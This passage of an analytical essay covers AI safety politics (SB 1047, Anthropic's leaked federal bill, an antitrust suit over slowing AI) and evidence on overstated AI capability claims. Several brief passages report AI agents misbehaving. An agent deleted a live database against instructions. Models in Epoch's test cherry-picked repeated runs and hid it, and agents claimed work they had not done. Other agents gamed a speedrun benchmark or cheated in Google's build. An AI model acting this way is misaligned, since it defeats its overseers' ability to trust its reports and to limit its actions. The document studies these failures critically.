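California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a better test because it was about catastrophic risk and companies had to take a side. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that neglected these duties if its model contributed to mass casualties or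 at least $500 million of damage, for instance through a cyberattack on infrastructure.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two large investors in start-ups. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted amendments, including one that limited the state's power to seek penalties before a model had done any harm.

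These positions fit the capture theory badly. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up, so the burden would have fallen on the large companies, most of which fought the bill. The positions also fit the theory about closed models badly. Opponents complained that nobody can shut down copies of a model that strangers have downloaded, although Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This complaint explains why Meta, which published its models' weights, opposed the bill, but not why OpenAI and Google, which kept their best models closed, also opposed it.

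The companies' opposition does fit the theory that the warnings were advertising. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in May 2023, which did not commit them to any action, and their companies later opposed the first major US bill that would have required them to act on it.

The bill's supporters also had interests in its passage. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Critics pointed out that an auditing requirement could bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake while the bill was still before the legislature, which removed the financial motive but didn't change the arguments for or against audits.

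Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it overlooked smaller models and warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security".

### Pre-emption and the rival committees

The companies next sought federal pre-emption of state AI laws, meaning a federal law that would override them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate then removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047.

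Both sides then put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single national framework for AI, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Most of its money in 2025 came from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to its federal filings. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political committees. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal ones. Public First Action does not have to name most of its donors, and this gift is public because Anthropic disclosed it.

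Some of the AI industry's richest members have spent heavily to defeat politicians who act on warnings about catastrophe, which would be odd if those warnings served the whole industry. Critics could still make a narrower charge against Anthropic, which competes partly on its reputation for safety and might gain from laws that make rivals do what it already does.

Brockman's position is harder to explain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he and Altman published a memo in November 2026 calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Fifteen months earlier, he had helped launch a committee whose first target was a legislator behind a law on catastrophic risk. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may want federal limits but no state ones.

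### Anthropic's leaked bill

Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. That October, Politico published a draft of the federal law, which Anthropic had been showing to legislators.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would inspect the labs, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

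Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already is:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so labs could shop around for the least demanding one.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
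- The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on the most advanced models, or suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Child safety laws would survive.

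Hashim also found that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, including with better rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had agreed to revise part of the draft.

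David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, attacked the same draft for being too strict. The draft defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the true leaders, but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about any threshold set only in computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years, so many more companies will be able to afford it. SB 1047 avoided this problem by also setting a minimum cost in dollars.

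Both complaints could be correct. The same law can require paperwork that small firms struggle to afford, do little to restrain a large firm, and remove the stricter state rules that the large firm would otherwise face. Such a law would look like regulatory capture, and the October draft is the best evidence of it in this dispute. But the draft doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. A company that believes in a danger may still prefer rules it finds tolerable, and Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly trying to protect itself from a hostile administration.

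### The proposals of November 2026

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

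VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. As described, this goes much further than the October draft. But it is an outline, and the leaked bill shows how much can change when a company's lawyers turn its principles into a bill.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small firms cannot. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that makes $10 billion, but 10% from one that makes $50 million. The objection is strong unless the law exempts the smaller company. Some AI safety advocates would resist a broad exemption, since people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

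The speed limit might help Anthropic in another way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether the rule favours Anthropic depends on which models it covers. If two labs four months apart must both wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any now in use, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

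*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* makes a similar case from the left. Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

So far the companies have gained little in Washington from their warnings. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that politicians had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. This doesn't show that the companies weren't seeking regulatory capture, but if they were, the warnings look like an ineffective way to get it.

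The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic. Amodei says the company has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. A company interested only in advertising has no obvious reason to do that, although outsiders can't check how much of the delay was for safety.

Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon's post attacked Anthropic as well as its rivals, which would be an unusual way to promote the company.

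### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's first essay within hours. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

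The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to "collective restraint". They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. The suit is therefore about who may decide to slow AI down, and it doesn't require the danger to be imaginary.

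It is up to the court to decide whether the companies agreed to anything. Public statements of support are weaker evidence than a secret contract, and the statements differed. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the labs could discuss certain safety issues. Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

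The case shows why even a company that really wants to slow down may find it difficult. If it acts alone, its rivals may overtake it. If it makes a deal with them, it may break antitrust law. If it asks for a law that binds everyone, critics call the request regulatory capture. A law would still be the most defensible of these options, because legislators can reject the company's wording and hear from people who don't work for it.

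### Campaigners and familiar harms

When campaigners who fear extinction back laws on deepfakes, children or jobs, critics accuse them of bait-and-switch. The accusation is fair if the organisers hide their funders or their other aims. Another warning sign is a measure that makes little sense as a remedy for the harm it is supposed to address.

ControlAI ran a campaign against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It had not hidden its larger concern about extinction risk from AI, which legislators could have found by looking up the group. Shortly before, it had campaigned around Britain's AI summit, and ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements a speech in which the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* based its case to legislators on the harm from deepfakes,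 and asked for legal liability to cover producing deepfakes as well as spreading them.

The proposed law was broader than most laws on deepfakes, which punish the people who make or share them, or the platforms that host them. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, a policy paper from ControlAI, wanted duties at every stage of what they called the supply chain, starting with a small number of model developers. Someone worried about extinction would also want legal control over developers. But the proposal makes sense for deepfakes alone, since a government can supervise a few developers more easily than billions of possible users. *Combatting deepfakes* compares this approach to how governments treat malware and child sexual abuse material.

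Some people who fear extinction from AI have criticised the campaign for exaggerating the threat from deepfakes, and suspect its real purpose was to slow AI down. Gabriel Alfour, who worked on the campaign, denies it misled anyone. He points out that most people find fake pornography of real people abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction.

The Future of Life Institute was more open about its allies and its target. It launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024, and its page *Combatting Deepfakes* names partners including ControlAI, women's rights groups and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The page's subtitle is about holding AI developers accountable. Actors had their own reasons to join, having gone on strike in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. After the pause letter, nearly all the partners must have known about the institute's fears about advanced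 AI. The campaign was the kind of open coalition that Stix and Maas had recommended.

Encode moved in the opposite direction, from present harms to catastrophic risk. Its founder started it in 2020 to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, the kind of software Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. It later co-sponsored SB 1047. This history doesn't fit a theory in which present harms are always the bait.

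Public First Action combines both kinds of interest, since it takes money from the AI company Anthropic and campaigns for safeguards. One of the first candidates it advertised for was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator known for her bills on children's online safety, and one of its allied committees is called Jobs and Democracy. Anthropic announced its gift, but a voter who sees an advertisement about protecting children may not know that an AI company helped pay for it.

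Companies on the other side have also used familiar concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dropped its Californian ballot proposal on children and chatbots and joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in backing a single measure. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the wording, but it backed the proposal openly. The advertisements against Bores are a clearer case of bait-and-switch. Think Big, a committee allied with Leading the Future, attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies US immigration enforcement. Bores says he left over that work, and one of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Federal law required the advertisements to name Think Big as the sponsor, but viewers could not have known from that name that the dispute was about AI regulation.

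## 2023 to 2026: which claims about language models and agents were overstated

People who call AI overhyped and people who fear it have both relied on mistaken claims about what it can do. Claims that a model passed an exam, solved a problem with a checkable answer, worked reliably for real users, or finished a whole project alone each need different evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, models improved enormously on checkable problems, and sceptics repeatedly underestimated them. Claims about reliable work and whole projects have proved less accurate.

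### Exam scores

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez re-estimated that rank in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). OpenAI's figure seemed to come from February sittings of the exam, which attract many people who failed the previous July. Compared with other groups, GPT-4 ranked much lower:

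| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (OpenAI's figure) | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez also questioned the grading of the essays, which had not followed the examiners' official guidelines. GPT-4's reported score was still high enough to pass, so the claim that it could pass the bar exam was reasonable. But it was an exaggeration to say that it outperformed 90% of candidates.

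A model can also do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, a kind of data leakage called contamination. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan checked for contamination using problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September of that year, but none published after 12 September. Problems don't become harder in one week, so the model had probably memorized the earlier ones.

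OpenAI checked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each test question and searching for them in the training data. This method catches exact copies but can miss questions that were reworded or given different names and numbers.

Even an uncontaminated exam score can be a poor guide to a language model's usefulness. Exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together. A law graduate who can answer 200 questions about legal rules will almost certainly notice if a client's contract is missing a page, so examiners don't test for that. A language model may have the ability the exam tests but lack others that nearly every human candidate has.

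The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work remains, even with broader tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of AI capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

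### Tasks with checkable answers

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. With reinforcement learning, a developer can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run each program to see whether it works, and adjust the model to make the successful approaches more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this technique with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. The technique is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

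METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of this progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of how each model's success rate fell as tasks got longer.

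| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on a new set of harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The figures up to early 2026 come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

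A model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, so someone cannot leave it alone with that much work and count on it being finished. If a model's chance of completing a task of length t is h ÷ (h + t), where h is its 50% horizon, then a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR fits this kind of curve, though the real slope varies.

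*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation may account for some of that gap, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that a model can take over. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers, but METR measured something much narrower.

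In mathematics a checkable result can be conclusive. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the 17-million-line proof with separate checks, and also confirmed a 76,000-line version. The problem had been open since 1859, so no model could have memorised the answer.

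A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge guided the approach, but told readers of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In September OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. It said about 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

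### Sceptical forecasts that events overtook

Narayanan's remark in September 2023 that scaling had nearly stopped producing improvements was a poor forecast of capability. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has grown about 400-fold since GPT-4. Some of that growth came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason, so he could still have been partly right about scaling.

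By December 2024, reports that new models had disappointed their developers had persuaded many commentators that scaling was over. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that month in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that this conclusion was premature. They said that letting models reason for longer might soon bring rapid gains, though probably uneven and unpredictable ones.

The gains have been uneven, as the essay predicted. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But progress on METR's checkable tasks has been fairly steady, and if anything faster than the earlier trend. The essay also advised readers not to trust industry leaders' forecasts. That advice is sensible because those leaders have something to sell, but Sam Altman was right about capability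 when he said, a month before the essay, that "there is no wall", and readers who followed the advice would have dismissed his comment.

People who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The original guess now looks reasonable compared with the 27 hours measured in November, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

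The fastest reversal was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" but found it impressive in some ways. According to results Mowshowitz reported, by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

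Some of the early failure was due to the setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on two features that its products already used. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning instead of losing it after each move, and the other condensed the record of the game when it grew too long.

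This makes both low and high scores harder to interpret. The 7.8% score that critics cited as the model's limit partly reflected the software around it. The 100% score came from a setup built for one company's models, and the same model scored 30 points lower on the standard setup. Nearly every model failed this test in March, but it is now weak evidence of what AI can't do.

Scores also rose quickly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on the hardest tier at the start of 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A sceptical argument based on a low score on a test with checkable answers will probably hold for months rather than years.

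### Dependable work

Customers need more from an AI agent than high average accuracy. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

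Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper*, a February 2026 essay, that an early version of the study covered 14 models released over 18 months and about 500 benchmark runs. The latest version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The researchers gave the models 165 general office and research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another, τ-bench. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made some of the agents' tools fail.

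To measure the consistency of outcomes, they calculated the share of runs, p, in which an agent succeeded at a task, then averaged this score over all tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Two agents can therefore have the same accuracy but very different consistency. For example, one might always complete the same six tasks out of ten, while the other completes each of the ten in three runs out of five. The first agent's owner can give the other four tasks to a person, but the second agent's owner never knows which results to trust.

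To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was of having succeeded:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

This is the Brier score from the forecasting tournaments, with the agent's confidence as the forecast and the scale reversed so that higher is better. To score well, an agent must be well calibrated and must also be more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that is 70% confident about everything and right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes.

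Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Newer models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still common.

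The consistency measure makes progress look smaller than it would to most users. Suppose an old agent always completes two tasks out of ten and always fails the other eight. Its accuracy is 20% and its consistency is 1, the maximum. A new agent always completes the same two tasks and completes each of the other eight 80% of the time. Its accuracy is 84%, but its consistency is only 0.49. Almost any customer would prefer the new agent. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically count as gains in reliability. That helps researchers study how agents fail, but agents can become more useful while their reliability scores stay flat.

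Errors in a test can also make models look worse than they are. Another team had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving 26. On those 26, the models were significantly more accurate and their confidence matched their results better. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and, for each, only one scaffold (the code, instructions and tools around a model that let it act as an agent).

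Their February essay gives reasons they might be wrong about the future. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They estimate that important unsupervised work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that language models are on course to reach it. Their doubts about capability have not always held up, but later tests can check this one because it specifies a threshold.

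Agents' mistakes do much less harm when a person checks the work, which helps to explain why so many programmers use agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to speed up a piece of AI training software using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compares two models on one task with a measurable result, and doesn't show how well either model would have done without a person.

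### An operating system for $916

In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that its agents had built an operating system able to run FreeDoom, a free version of a 1990s video game. It said that the agents had worked from a single prompt and that the run had cost $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the announcement that week and found several problems:

- The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not explain how many attempts it had taken to write.
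- The agents seemed to have cheated in an earlier run. Google added safeguards and ran the task again, but did not report how many trial runs there had been.
- Google said that no human had guided or corrected the final run, without defining what would count as guidance or stating whether anyone had restarted or approved anything.
- Simple operating systems are common student projects with public code. Google raised the possibility that the agents had reproduced existing code but reported no check for it.
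- Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could test the claim.

The advertised price is the most misleading part. Two working weeks on the prompt by an engineer who costs $100 an hour would have added $8,000, nearly nine times that price. Nobody outside Google knows the real cost. Rabanser and colleagues did credit Google for publishing the cost of the run and the amount of text the agents had processed, which many companies leave out.

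They still concluded that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected that, as the essay had just shown, Google disclosed too little for anyone to know whether its agents had got stuck. The reader has a point about this case, but experiments in which outsiders could read the logs support the conclusion better.

### Research by agents

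Forecasts of very rapid progress often assume that AI will soon do AI research. Epoch AI tested part of this assumption by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that improved on an existing one. For the test, it chose a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

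On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain from the human method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives a figure of about 2% for Fable 5, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and Fable 5 described some of the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

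Contamination affected this test as well. Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing its work, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without attribution. But the newer models still failed to match the original result, so they had difficulty carrying out an idea even after training on it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, which had no automatic score. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both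 clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The specialists who collaborated on the test had underestimated this ability. Beforehand, nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

The failures were in judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and neither spent half of its credit for using the model. They asked AI reviewers for criticism about 15 times, and their own reviewer rejected every draft, raising many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

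Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approaches. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in this debate could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

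Newer models have had similar trouble on a larger set of problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, on 15 open research problems. It found that most of the 135 submissions failed basic checks of honesty and accuracy. In 85 of them the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. When the graders also counted near misses, the GPT-6 Astra agent came close on four of the 15 problems, more than any other agent.

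Agents have done better at research with a measurable goal. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. It also broke the spirit of the rules in several ways, so people had to separate its real gains from the rest. Anthropic reports that its agents, which could measure their progress on safety benchmarks, found a method for reducing bad behaviour in models, such as deception, that worked better than experienced researchers' ideas. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

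This kind of help may already be speeding up AI development, even though agents can't run a whole project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that outperform the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. But outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

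Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slowest part of research will limit any such acceleration. If agents make half the work 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast. The argument is correct, but it depends on the slow half staying slow. Agents' judgment may improve, and some important advances may need little judgment.

### What separated sound claims from overstated ones

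| Claim | Could others check the result? | Independent test? | Repeated runs? | Real users? | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranked in the top 10% on the bar exam | Partly | Yes, later | No | No | The pass was plausible; the rank was too high |
| AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Sound |
| Models have a 27-hour time horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sound for METR's tasks, but not as a measure of whole jobs |
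| Agents built an operating system for $916 | No | No | Not reported | No | Unproven, and the price left out work |
| Models invented better training methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the models picked the best | No | Overstated |

Whether a claim could be checked independently mattered more than who made it. Anthropic had an interest in proving the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone with a suitable computer can check the proof. Google had a similar interest in its operating system but released nothing to check. Epoch's test shows why a measurable result is not enough, since both models had real scores but their developers chose which ones to report.

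Whether repeated runs and real users matter depends on how many successes a task requires. If an agent finds a valid proof once in every 100 attempts, and a computer can check each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99%, and the failures use up only computing time. An airline agent that handles 500 refunds and gets one in 100 wrong will give about five customers the wrong amount. The airline agent is much less ready to work alone, even though it is right 99 times as often as the proof-finding agent.

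An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. An attacker who uses AI to break into a computer can try many times, can tell when an attempt has worked, and needs only one success. In this respect hacking is more like searching for a proof than handling refunds, so evidence that agents do ordinary jobs unreliably is only weak evidence that they are harmless.

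## 2025 and 2026: the critics' later position and what made them revise it

Narayanan and Kapoor had aimed the "snake oil" charge at products that do not work. In April 2025 they took on the harder case of AI that works and keeps getting better. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, rather than something like a new species. They present this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

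In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology, after their essay. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done, so they would write more about AI's medium-term future and less about its present effects. In the newsletter, they now describe the earlier project as one about "dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now".

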